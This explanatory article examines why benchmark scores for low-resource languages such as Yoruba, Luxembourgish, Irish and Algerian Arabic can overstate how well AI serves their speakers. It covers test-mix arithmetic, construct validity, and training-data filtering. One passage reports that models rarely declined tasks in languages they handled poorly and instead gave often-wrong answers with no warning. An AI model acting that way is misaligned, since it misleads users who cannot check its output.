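# Why benchmark scores for low-resource languages can overstate how well AI serves their speakers

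## What a benchmark score for a language is, and how one language varies

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions or sentences to translate, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually get one benchmark score per language. For a language with little digital text, that score can overstate how well a model serves its speakers. Test items and training text mostly use the formal written standard, while people writing to a chatbot often use dialect, improvised spelling, Latin letters in place of their own script, or two languages in one sentence. The overstatement varies by language and model, and it can be small.

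### How test items become a claim of support

To produce a benchmark score for a language, someone writes or translates a set of items with agreed answers, and a program gives each item to the model and marks the reply. The score is the share of correct replies or, for translation and other open-ended tasks, the average of graded marks, with every item counting equally. If all the items are in edited standard prose, the score measures only how well the model handles that kind of writing.

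Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, gives results on Global-MMLU, a 42-language version of a well-known general-knowledge test. Each result is a percentage of the same model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 98.5% for Yoruba and 99.2% for Swahili, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 87.0% and 94.0%. If Fable 5.2 had answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, it would have answered a little under 89% correctly in Yoruba. The best model therefore does almost as well in Yoruba as in English on this test, which is an achievement. Anthropic also advises developers to test the languages they need and to submit text in its native script rather than in transliteration, though many users type in transliteration.

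Numbers like these make it easy to say that a model "supports" a language, but the word has no fixed meaning. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) separates three possible meanings: the languages a model lists when asked, the languages in which it can produce text that is actually in that language, and the languages in which it does demanding tasks reliably. The researchers asked five leading models for a list of supported languages, using 20 differently worded English prompts. Pooled over all 20 prompts, the lists ranged from 18 languages for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 187 for GPT-5.4 and for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183 languages depending on the wording. The researchers then had each model write a sentence in every language it had listed and ran the sentences through GlotLID, a program that identifies languages. Llama's 183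 fell to 134, and only English turned up every time. Some of that drop may be due to GlotLID's errors, since small languages are also hard for identification programs, but the lists already varied with the prompt wording before GlotLID was used.

The same study found that the models rarely declined a task in a language they handled badly. They usually gave an answer, which was often wrong, and a user who cannot check it has no warning.

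Coverage, unlike support in any of these senses, is the share of a language's actual users and uses for which a system works acceptably. Support is typically a yes or no for a whole language, while coverage can be 95% or 40%, and two models with the same benchmark score can differ in coverage. For example, about 300,000 people in the Italian province of South Tyrol communicate mainly in German dialects in everyday life, according to *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026). Several chatbots answered yes when Platzgummer asked them the title question, which is South Tyrolean for "do you understand me?" Yet the dialects have no code of their own in the ISO list that catalogues of language data rely on, and the big multilingual test suites leave them out. Any serious model supports German, but it is much harder to find out how well it covers South Tyrolean speakers.

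### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language has little digital text or little labelled data (text that people have annotated with the right answers), however many people speak it. The usual reference is the classification in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts about 2,500 languages into six groups, using the number of datasets in two large research catalogues to measure labelled data and the number of Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text.

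| Class and name | Data situation in 2020 | Examples | Speakers | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | virtually none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 1.0 billion | 88.17% |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Greenlandic, Bhojpuri | 1.0 billion | 8.93% |
| 2, Hopefuls | a small set of labelled data | Zulu, Maltese, Irish | 300 million | 0.76% |
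| 3, Rising Stars | strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 1.1 billion | 1.13% |
| 4, Underdogs | much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Hungarian, Korean | 1.6 billion | 0.72% |
| 5, Winners | plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 2.5 billion | 0.28% |

Joshi and colleagues treat classes 0 to 2 as the languages with limited data or none. These classes still partly predict how newer models perform. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked five models for longer pieces of writing in 141 languages, all five stayed in the requested language for class 5 and performed similarly in classes 2 to 4, but their results differed in classes 0 and 1.

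Still, the classification is rough. It counts datasets and pages without assessing their contents, and it is six years old. Researchers also disagree about what "low-resource" means. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers, whose definitions drew variously on politics and money, people and devices, existing data and tools, and how much say a community has in what gets built. Two languages in class 1 can be quite different. Kalaallisut, or Greenlandic, has about 50,000 speakers and is the official language of Greenland. Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers and is endangered, yet it has the higher rating for digital support.

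Speaker numbers and amounts of text come apart even more sharply among large languages. Joshi and colleagues open with a puzzle about two official languages they do not name, one with 29 million native speakers and the other with 18 million. The first has 2 million Wikipedia articles, the second 5,500. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, measured the pattern across languages by counting the models that developers had posted for each one on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. On a logarithmic scale, speaker numbers account for about 30% of the variation in model counts. The slope of their fitted line implies that a language with ten times the speakers has only about twice the models. Nigerian Pidgin has roughly 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models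 as Igbo with 31 million. (A posted model shows that somebody made an effort, as the researchers point out, and not that the result works.)

How many models a language has depends mostly on whether institutions use it. Occhini and colleagues found that model counts start to fall much faster after about the 116th language in the ranking, and nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of states or international bodies. Ministries, courts, schools and newspapers produce text every day in the languages they use. When they use a different language from the one people speak, even tens of millions of speakers can leave very little text in their own language for a model to train on.

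### The ways one language varies

Any identifiable form of a language is a variety, including the standard. The standard is shared across regions, and people tend to regard it as the best form. Dictionaries and grammars codify it, and schools and other institutions enforce it. A text can depart from the standard in several ways, and Luxembourgish has examples of three. *A Subword Embedding Approach for Variation Detection in Luxembourgish User Comments* (Lutgen, Plum and Purschke, 2026) examines about 1.42 million reader comments on the site of the broadcaster RTL and groups words that people write in more than one way.

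A regional dialect depends on where a speaker comes from. "Tomorrow" is *muer* in standard Luxembourgish, *muar* in the south and *moar* mostly in the east. The comments contained 6,577 instances of *muer*, 604 of *muar* and 338 of *moar*, and writers mostly kept to one form.

A sociolect is a variety of a language used by a particular social group, such as an age group, a class or an ethnic community. Luxembourgish, for example, has two common words for "fast", *séier* and *schnell*, and the older speakers are, the more they prefer *séier*.

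An orthography is a system of spelling and script. Some language varieties use several, and others have no fixed one. Luxembourgish has an official orthography, but schools teach it inconsistently, and in the comments *Zäit* ("time") also appears as *Zeit*, *Zait*, *Zéit* and *Zaït*. Orthographic variation also includes romanised text, which is text typed in Latin letters in a language whose standard script is a different one.

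Register is the form of language that suits a situation, and it can change even when the speaker's region and age group stay the same. The same French speaker writes *je ne sais pas* ("I don't know") in a letter to the tax office and *je sais pas* to a friend.

Code-mixing, or code-switching, is the use of two or more languages in one message or sentence. It can happen inside a single word. An Algerian Facebook user quoted in *ASDA* (2017), a French-language paper on parsing Algerian dialect, wrote *ntélécharger*, the French verb for "download" with an Arabic prefix that marks the subject.

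In much of the world these differences occur together. In diglossia, people write and teach a formal variety of a language but speak other varieties every day. The standard example is Arabic, which has more than 400 million speakers and is official in 22 countries. Arabic speakers learn Modern Standard Arabic at school and use it for writing and formal conversation. At home they speak Algerian, Egyptian or another regional Arabic, which can differ from the standard in everyday words and grammar as well as accent. So when they switch to an informal register, they usually switch to a dialect too. Social media brought these spoken varieties into writing. *Sexism detection* (2021), which describes a corpus of Algerian comments, gives the example *rani fer7ana*, "I am happy". This is dialect written in Latin letters, with a 7 for an Arabic consonant that the Latin alphabet lacks, a way of writing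 called Arabizi. German speakers in South Tyrol have a milder form of diglossia, using standard German for most formal writing and dialect on WhatsApp.

The full comment from *ASDA* shows the kind of text a model may have to handle: *mais nchallah ghadi nab9a ntélécharger ghi manah* (roughly, "but God willing, from now on we will only download from this operator"). *Mais* is French. The rest is Algerian dialect in Latin letters, with the digit 9 for a consonant and a half-French verb, *ntélécharger*. French is also common in the collection of about 1,500 annotated sentences of this North African Arabizi described in *Enriching the NArabizi Treebank* (2023), where it makes up 36% of the words and other tokens.

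If a model misreads that comment, the cause could be the dialect vocabulary, the script, the digit, the French, or a combination of features that would be harmless separately. A single failure can't show which, and neither can a low average over a thousand such comments. Even human analysts with time to look closely have trouble separating the causes. Lutgen and colleagues sorted around 800 groups of related Luxembourgish words and allowed each group up to three labels, because different kinds of variation turned up in the same group. Regional forms, for instance, usually break the official spelling too. The spelling *öng* for *eng* ("one") records a rounded vowel that some people pronounce. The researchers warn that linguistic variation, personal habit and change over time are often intertwined in such text. They found 394 groups that involved spelling and only 8 that were visibly regional,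 which fits a country whose dialects have largely levelled out. These counts suggest that the mix of causes differs by language, so the same proportions shouldn't be expected in Arabic.

### Small official languages and large unofficial ones

Icelandic, Luxembourgish and Irish are small languages, but each is an official language of a state, which affects what text is available in it. Institutions publish laws, public notices and parliamentary records in official languages, and researchers can reuse these documents, while most private messages stay private.

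Irish is the clearest example. The translation data behind the Irish language model in *gaBERT* (2021) included text from the government portal, Kerry County Council, the Department of Justice, the Language Commissioner and the European Commission's translators, along with articles from the *Irish Times* site. *Transformers for Low-Resource Languages* (2024) adds staff notices, annual reports and press releases. The European Commission releases its professional translations for all official EU languages, so Irish has formal text that many far larger languages lack. The sources were much the same in *SemiAdapt and SemiLoRA* (2025), which lists legislation, European Parliament proceedings, EU publications and exam papers.

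Luxembourgish developed mainly as a spoken language, became official only in 1984, and spread into more kinds of writing with digital media (*Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, 2026). It has about 400,000 speakers. Joshi and colleagues put it in class 1, but Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, argue that its data now look more like those of a high-resource language, with news, parliamentary transcripts, a growing Wikipedia and dictionary examples. RTL comments are also plentiful, and they are informal, but privacy agreements kept Schwager and colleagues from sharing their dataset. Developers tend to use edited text. The translation system in *LuxMT Technical Report* (2026) learned from RTL articles and parliamentary debates. The benchmark in *Do LLMs Know What Luxembourgish Borrows?*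 (2026) comes from RTL's news archive alone, and the paper cautions that it does not represent all Luxembourgish.

Icelandic has moved furthest away from relying mainly on institutional text. Its largest curated collection, the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, was mostly news, legal documents and other copy-edited text when *A Warm Start and a Clean Crawled Corpus* (2022) used it, and the paper noted that the collection might not reflect how people write online. The corpus's curators later added social media and forum posts. By October 2026, *Beyond IceBERT* (Einarsson, 2026) had assembled 9 billion tokens (the word pieces that models process) of open Icelandic text, up from 2.7 billion for the 2022 model, and web pages made up a good part of it. Icelandic also shows that a language with few speakers can have plenty of text.

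Nigerian Pidgin, Bhojpuri and Algerian Arabic have the opposite profile, with many speakers, little official writing, and any written record leaning towards social media. The common problem for these languages is that there is no test or the score is plainly low. A reassuring score that doesn't carry over to daily use is more of a risk for Irish or Luxembourgish, which have formal text good enough for training and testing, and for Arabic, which has a well-resourced standard form but much less documented spoken varieties.

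### How unevenly AI serves languages now

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published by its economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler in August 2026, plots the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses with content in it. It does not test AI models. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, and languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. This is good evidence of how much text is available for training, but weaker evidence of what a model can do, because models carry over much of what they learn in one language to another. Claude's Yoruba score is also hard to reconcile with any simple rule that little web text means poor results.

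AI use is just as uneven. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), the longer World Bank study behind the August piece, reports that in May 2025 ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones. Language is only one possible cause of this gap. In low-income countries, a 5 GB mobile data package costs more than 15% of the average person's budget, and few people have basic digital skills.

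In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the role of language by adjusting for socioeconomic and demographic factors. They estimate that countries where low-resource languages dominate have a share of AI users about 20% lower than otherwise expected. They suggest that models are less useful in those languages because they perform worse. The estimate is consistent with that explanation, but people might also avoid chatbots because they assume they work only in English.

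## How the mix of test items can make a score higher than users' experience

A model is often more accurate on one variety of a language than on another, so its average accuracy depends on the mix of varieties. Benchmark developers choose the mix in the test, which differs from the mix in users' messages.

### The arithmetic

Let a(v) be the model's accuracy on variety v, t(v) the share of test items in that variety, and u(v) the share of users' messages in it. The shares t(v) make up the test mix and the shares u(v) the usage mix. Each mix adds up to 100%. Summing over all varieties (Σ):

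- benchmark score = Σ t(v) × a(v)
- users' accuracy = Σ u(v) × a(v)
- overstatement = Σ (t(v) − u(v)) × a(v)

Suppose a model gets 90% right on formal text and 75% on informal text, and that 95% of the test is formal but only 30% of users' messages are.

| Variety | Accuracy | Test share | Usage share | Points towards the score | Points towards users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 90% | 95% | 30% | 85.50 | 27.00 |
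| Informal | 75% | 5% | 70% | 3.75 | 52.50 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 89.25 | 79.50 |

The model scores 89.25% on the test, but users get 79.5%, so the score overstates their experience by 9.75 points. With only two varieties, we can also get this figure with one multiplication. The test has 65 percentage points more formal text than real usage, and the model is 15 points better on formal text, so the overstatement is 65% of 15, or 9.75 points.

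So the overstatement is zero if the model does equally well on both varieties, or if the test mixes them in the same proportions as users do. It can't exceed the gap in the model's accuracy between the two varieties. If a newer model were only 2 points worse on informal text, the same test would overstate its accuracy by 1.3 points.

A score understates users' experience when the test has too much of whatever the model does badly. If the model got 70% on dense legal prose and 85% on chat, the same mixes would give a score of 70.75%, while users would get 80.5%. Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts*, point out that some small subgroups in classification data are very easy, so giving these rare kinds of input more weight can raise a score.

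*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) shows how the mix of items affects scores on existing benchmarks, though it looks at the mix of subject areas rather than varieties, as in this example. Removing items to rebalance the areas shifted overall accuracy significantly on benchmarks where results were uneven across areas. Accuracy tended to stay stable where results were even.

### Correcting the mix

If the usage mix is known, the score can be corrected by replacing t(v) with u(v). Gans (2026) recommends this in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, with weights from usage logs. Each test item gets a weight equal to its variety's share of usage divided by that variety's share of the test. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes this as a general technique for moving from one population to another. In the invented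 example, an informal item would count 14 times and a formal one about a third of a time. Fifty informal items out of 1,000 would then carry 70% of the weight, so the confidence interval would be wide. The method also assumes that the informal test items resemble the informal messages people send.

Gans gives a reason to expect the score to be too high when nobody knows the usage mix. If a bridge's spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. In Gans's model, the long spans stand for regions of the task space where the AI system knows little, and a benchmark that samples every region equally gives them too little weight. The argument applies to a language only if its most widely used varieties also have the least training text. That is plausible for spoken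 Arabic, but less so for Icelandic, which has plenty of web text.

Weighting groups equally is a defensible alternative to weighting them by their share of usage. Maxson and colleagues give the example of a model that detects 95% of cases in a group making up nine tenths of the total, and 10% of cases in the remaining tenth. Its average detection rate is 86.5% if the groups are weighted by size, but 52.5% if they are weighted equally. *DIALECTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for dialects and closely related languages, uses the same distinction between demographic utility, which weights languages by their number of speakers, and linguistic utility, which weights them equally. An average over users measures how often a provider's service works, but a small dialect community can get very poor results without changing that average much.

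Coverage can also be quite different from average accuracy. If acceptable service meant at least 80% accuracy on a variety, the invented model would cover only 30% of messages, even though its average accuracy for users is 79.5%.

### Why F1 and BLEU do not average

Accuracy is easy to recombine because every item adds either one or zero to a count. Other common measures, such as F1, don't work this way. Researchers use F1 for tasks such as finding names in a text. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses.

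*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with groups of 10 and 90 items. Accuracy is 90% in the small group and 80% in the large one. The average of these, weighted by group size, is 81%, the same as the accuracy on all 100 items. F1 is 66.7% in the small group and 80.0% in the large one. The weighted average is 78.7%, but F1 on all 100 items is 79.6%.

The mismatch arises because F1 ignores the items the model correctly labelled negative, which make up eight of the ten in the small group. Each group's weight in the joint F1 is its value of 2TP + FP + FN, which is 3 for the small group and 90 for the large one. These weights depend partly on the model's own mistakes, so usage shares can't simply replace them.

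BLEU, a long-standing measure for machine translation, compares runs of one to four words in a model's output with a reference translation. It calculates the percentage of runs of each length that match across the whole test set, takes the geometric mean of the four percentages, and lowers the score if the total output is shorter than the reference. Suppose that half the reference text is informal, and that the model's translations are 20% too short for that half and 20% too long for the formal half. The total length then matches the reference, so there is no penalty, even though the penalty would lower the informal half's BLEU score by 22% if that half were scored alone.

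Reporting F1 and BLEU separately for each variety is safest. An evaluator who needs one number can reweight the underlying counts and then calculate the measure. Neither step helps where spelling varies. A good answer may then not match the reference, so BLEU and exact matching can score it too low, as *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) describes.

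### Bounds for varieties nobody has tested

The formula needs an accuracy for every variety. If a test has no romanised text, the score leaves out that variety, even though people who type that way still use the service. Researchers have measured the share of romanised messages in an Indian health service.

Economists handle missing data of this kind by working out what the data establish, then setting the unknown part to its lowest and highest possible values. Charles Manski proposed this method in 1989, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains it. Here, the accuracy users experience is at least the sum of u(v) × a(v) over the tested varieties, and at most that sum plus the untested share of usage.

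Suppose that the informal messages in the invented example, which make up 70% of all messages, are split into 50% in the standard script and 20% romanised, and that the 75% accuracy holds only for the standard script. The tested varieties contribute 27 + 37.5 = 64.5 points. The untested romanised messages could add anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so users' accuracy would be between 64.5% and 84.5%. Even the higher figure is below the score of 89.25%, so the score is at least 4.75 points too high.

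Only romanised test items or an assumption can narrow this range, so testing more formal text, or more informal text in the standard script, won't help. People often assume that the missing results resemble the observed ones, which here gives 80.6%. *Coping with Inductive Risk* argues that such assumptions are rarely credible outside ideal experiments. They look especially weak here because a shortage of romanised text could both keep it out of the test and make the model worse at it.

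A milder assumption is that the model does no better on romanised text than on other informal text, which lowers the top of the range to 79.5%. Also assuming that it gets at least 40% of the romanised text right raises the bottom to 72.5%. Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

### Whether the test measures what users need

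Even if the test includes every variety, a(v) is the accuracy on the test's tasks, and people may want something else from the model. Construct validity, a concept from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several aspects of it. Content validity is how well the items represent all the important parts of what is being measured, so a test of "Luxembourgish" made entirely of news prose would have low content validity. Ecological validity is how relevant the test is to real settings. An exam question in flawless dialect could still have low ecological validity if nobody would ask a chatbot such a question.

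Bean and colleagues examined 445 language-model benchmarks on all kinds of subjects, with the help of 29 expert reviewers. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Easily obtained datasets supplied all the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity.

Tests for small languages are narrower still. Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that languages in classes 0 to 2 of Joshi and colleagues' classification typically had tests for only one to three types of task, compared with a median of 14 for the best-resourced languages. In class 0, more than half of the evaluations were translation or classification tasks, such as sentiment classification.

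People use chatbots for more than labelling the sentiment of sentences. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Schoolwork was the main purpose for most users in two thirds of countries, and two thirds of users had at least one conversation for leisure. A model can label sentiment correctly and still explain a maths problem badly in the same language.

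Multiple-choice tests can hide weak writing in particular, because the model only has to read a question and pick a letter. With four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%. Global-MMLU, on which Claude Fable 5.2 nearly matched its English result in Yoruba, uses this format. That result is good evidence that the model understands written Yoruba questions, but much weaker evidence that it writes Yoruba well. Tests of writing are harder to build because many small languages lack reference texts and reliable automatic scoring. *MUG-Eval* (2025) avoids this problem by having two copies of a model exchange messages in the target language to solve a task together. The score depends on whether they solve it, though a human reader might still find the messages odd.

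Another check is to compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models rank in the same order on a Yoruba exam as on an English geography quiz, the exam may mostly reflect general ability.

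Accuracy is also only a stand-in for usefulness. *GlobalBench* (2023), which tracks language technology worldwide, acknowledges that accuracy, F1 and BLEU have no direct connection to how well a system serves speakers. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) adds that users may benefit unequally from the same level of performance. An error in a medicine dose, for example, can do much more harm than an error in a film recommendation.

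### People missing from the logs

Usage logs, the obvious source for u(v), cover only the people who kept using the system and the language they settled on. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models how poor service can shrink a group of users. In each round, a group keeps some of its users, fewer if the error rate is high, and gains new ones. The developer then retrains the system on data from its current users. In one simulation, two groups started with equal size and similarly high accuracy. Chance made one slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) reaches a similar result under fairly mild assumptions.

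Logs can be misleading even without retraining. In the simplest version of Hashimoto and colleagues' model, the share of users who stay each month equals the accuracy they get, so each group's size settles at its monthly arrivals divided by its error rate. Suppose 300 formal and 700 informal writers join the invented service every month and all send equally many messages. The formal group settles at 300 / 0.10 = 3,000 people and the informal group at 700 / 0.25 = 2,800. Informal text then makes up 48% of the logs, although 70% of the people who tried the service write informally. An analyst using those logs would estimate users' accuracy at 82.8% and the overstatement at 6.5 points instead of 9.75. Real users don't leave at exactly these rates, and some have no alternative, but logs underrepresent the group that gets worse service whenever poor service drives people away. The shortfall in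 AI users that Misra and colleagues estimated for countries where low-resource languages dominate would fit this pattern.

Some speakers keep using AI but switch to another language. For *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where most people speak the creole Papiamentu (Papiamento in Aruba). Most students preferred to speak the creole with friends (83.3%) and family (73.8%), but 66.7% mostly used English with AI. The students also chatted with a bot, mostly in English. The bot's opening message was in English, which may have influenced their choice in that chat, but this explains less of what they reported about their general habits.

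Daepp and Slaughter found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, English was the main chat language for more users than estimates of the population's English ability suggest. They also compared how often people used each language with 15 models' average score in that language on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam benchmark. Most languages scoring below about 65% appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Arabic was among these rarely used languages, despite having hundreds of millions of speakers. African languages averaged 41.3% and were almost absent from the chats.

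These data can't establish that poor performance caused the switch. Students may prefer English because their coursework is in English. Models have also improved since 2024. The study left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, so a person who tried Igbo twice and gave up would not appear in it. Switching is easy for fluent English speakers but isn't an option for people without good English. Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of better models as a natural experiment, to see whether people use their own language more once models handle it well.

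## Where training text for small languages comes from and what filtering removes

A model's accuracy on a language variety depends partly on how much text in that variety it was trained on, and most training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. To turn these into a training set, developers use programs that extract the readable text from each page, label its language, and remove duplicates and pages that look like junk. A comment written in dialect can be lost at any of these steps. WhatsApp messages aren't collected in the first place because they aren't on public web pages.

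### Bibles, encyclopedias and news

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) presents a public training set built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots dating from 2013 to 2024. The set holds 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages other than English. Each language-script pair is a separate entry, so Standard Arabic has one entry for Arabic letters and another for Latin letters. In 1,320 of the 1,868 pairs, more than half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible.

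To measure this, Penedo and colleagues listed the websites that supplied each low-resource language's text and averaged each site's share across languages. Many of the same sites recurred. The researchers labeled the most frequent ones by hand as Bible-related or part of the Wikipedia family, then calculated how much of each language's text came from them. The Bible-related list includes Bible societies and the Jehovah's Witnesses. Because this method classifies pages by address and ignores their content, it misses scripture on sites outside the list and would count a Jehovah's Witnesses article about household budgets as Bible-related.

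Every pair also counts equally, whether it has twenty documents or three million. Only 1,226 pairs have more than 100 documents, and only 203 have at least 10,000. The figure describes the hundreds of languages that barely exist online well, but not Icelandic, which has 3 million documents, or the larger spoken varieties of Arabic. FineWeb2 has 844 million words labeled Moroccan Arabic, which is a lot for a variety that people mainly speak, and 345 million labeled Egyptian. It has 39 times as many words in Standard Arabic as in Moroccan and 95 times as many as in Egyptian.

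Penedo and colleagues give two reasons why so much of this text is scripture. Many languages have little other text online, and the program that labels text by language learned many of them mostly from the Bible. It probably recognises a language more readily in scripture than in a recipe or an argument about football, so everyday text that is online may still be left out of the collection for its language.

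*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), from a European project, covers fewer languages than FineWeb2 but in greater depth, with about 30 trillion tokens in close to 200 language-script pairs. Biblical sites supply more than half the documents in up to 25 of its datasets, especially those for African languages. That is a much smaller share of datasets than in FineWeb2, probably because HPLT leaves out most of the smallest languages.

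Oepen and colleagues also ran a program that labels each document in 104 of the languages by register, meaning the kind of text it is, such as a news report, how-to guide or discussion forum. Narrative text, which includes news reports as its largest part, is usually the most common category, though sales copy equals or overtakes it in the bigger European languages. In the project's previous release, blogs and encyclopedia articles were the most frequent subtypes. The researchers think the ranking changed because they removed duplicates more thoroughly, since the same Wikipedia pages had appeared in successive crawls. If so, a routine step like removing duplicates can change which register dominates a training set.

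### A translation experiment with religious text

Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025), in *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, tested whether a system that has learned Guinea-Bissau Creole, or Kiriol, from scripture can cope with everyday sentences. Over 90% of Guinea-Bissau's population uses Kiriol, but the official language is Portuguese, and almost all the public digital text in Kiriol is religious or comes from dictionaries.

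The researchers collected 29,876 Bible verses, 6,880 passages from the Jehovah's Witnesses' magazine *The Watchtower* and 1,603 example sentences from a dictionary, all in Kiriol, Portuguese and English. They trained small translation models from scratch, in both directions between Kiriol and each of the other two languages, with five training runs per direction. The main test used 1,000 of the dictionary sentences, which deal with things like food, family and work. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over all directions and runs.

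| Training text | Score on Bible verses | Score on *Watchtower* passages | Score on dictionary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible only | 21.2 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Bible and *Watchtower* | 20.6 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| The same plus 300 dictionary sentences | 21.4 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| The same plus 600 dictionary sentences | 20.8 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| All sources, with the 600 sentences repeated five times | 20.1 | 8.5 | 11.9 |

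A model trained only on the Bible was almost useless on a religious magazine, whose language is more modern and informal. When trained on both the Bible and the magazine, the model scored about a fifth as high on everyday sentences as on Bible verses. Adding 300 dictionary sentences, less than 1% of the training text, nearly doubled the everyday score.

Sentence length, rather than religious content, explains some of this. The dictionary sentences are much shorter than the rest, and models trained on the shorter half of the religious sentences scored 3.3 on the dictionary sentences, against 1.2 for models trained on the longer half. The added sentences also came from the same dictionary as the test, so the models may have partly learned its style. A native speaker who rated samples of the translations saw hardly any improvement from the 600 extra sentences. Rowe and colleagues suspect that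 both sets of translations were too poor for the difference to show. A large multilingual model might do better with the same text, because it can draw on what it learned from Portuguese and other languages.

Earlier studies could easily miss the problem because they tested on the same kind of text they trained on. Rowe and colleagues give two examples. Mueller and colleagues (2020) trained translation models on Bibles in more than 1,000 languages and tested them on other Bible passages. Liu and colleagues (2021) added dictionary data to Bible text in Basque and Navajo and found no improvement, but they also tested on the Bible. The Kiriol results show that testing this way can miss a large improvement on everyday language. Adding the 600 dictionary sentences more than doubled the score on everyday sentences but made practically no difference on Bible verses.

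### Training on one kind of text at a time

Scripture is an extreme case. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) compared more ordinary kinds of web text. They sorted an earlier HPLT release by register and trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of nine main registers and a few narrower or overlapping categories. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, with some repetition for the rarer registers. They then tested the models on nine standard benchmarks, mostly of science knowledge and common sense. All the training text and tests were in English.

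The model trained on the unsorted mix did better than any model limited to one main register. Among the single registers, how-to guides and descriptions of things or people worked best, and opinion pieces also did well. News was among the worst, although developers usually regard it as good text. The best models were trained on a combination of instructions, descriptions and opinion. Adding discussion forums and transcribed speech to that combination lowered the average score.

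If the result for news holds outside English, a small language whose web text is mostly news has less useful training material than its word count suggests. Myntti and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that their results may not apply to other languages.

The result for discussion forums is harder to interpret because, as the researchers point out, forum posts may be poor training text or may just have taken up space that more useful text would have filled. None of the nine benchmarks measures how well a model understands a casual message. A developer who chose training text by these scores would cut back on forum posts, which are probably among the web texts most like what people type to a chatbot. The scores would rise even if the model became worse at understanding such messages.

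### How a program labels the language of a text

Many programs that identify a text's language use short sequences of letters. GlotLID, which Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb2, stores a learned list of numbers for each of many words and letter sequences. To label a text, it averages the lists for the words and sequences in that text, then converts the average into probabilities for its nearly 1,900 labels, which add up to 1. The text gets the label with the highest probability, which also serves as a confidence score.

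Developers then discard texts whose language labels have low confidence scores. mC4, an older multilingual collection, includes only documents scoring above 0.7, whatever the language. Penedo and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each language, at one standard deviation below its median confidence but never lower than 0.3 or higher than 0.9. A language with a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, gets a cut-off of 0.80. In their trials, a cut-off of about 0.3 worked best for Swahili, but it still removed almost 65% of the documents labelled as Swahili.

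A language-identification program is more likely to mislabel or discard some kinds of everyday writing. It can only classify a dialect without its own label as another variety or as noise. Improvised spelling produces letter sequences that were rare in the program's training text, so the program has less evidence for identifying the language. Mixed text splits the probability between languages. If a comment that is half French and half Algerian Arabic gets 0.5 for each, a cut-off of 0.7 removes it from both collections.

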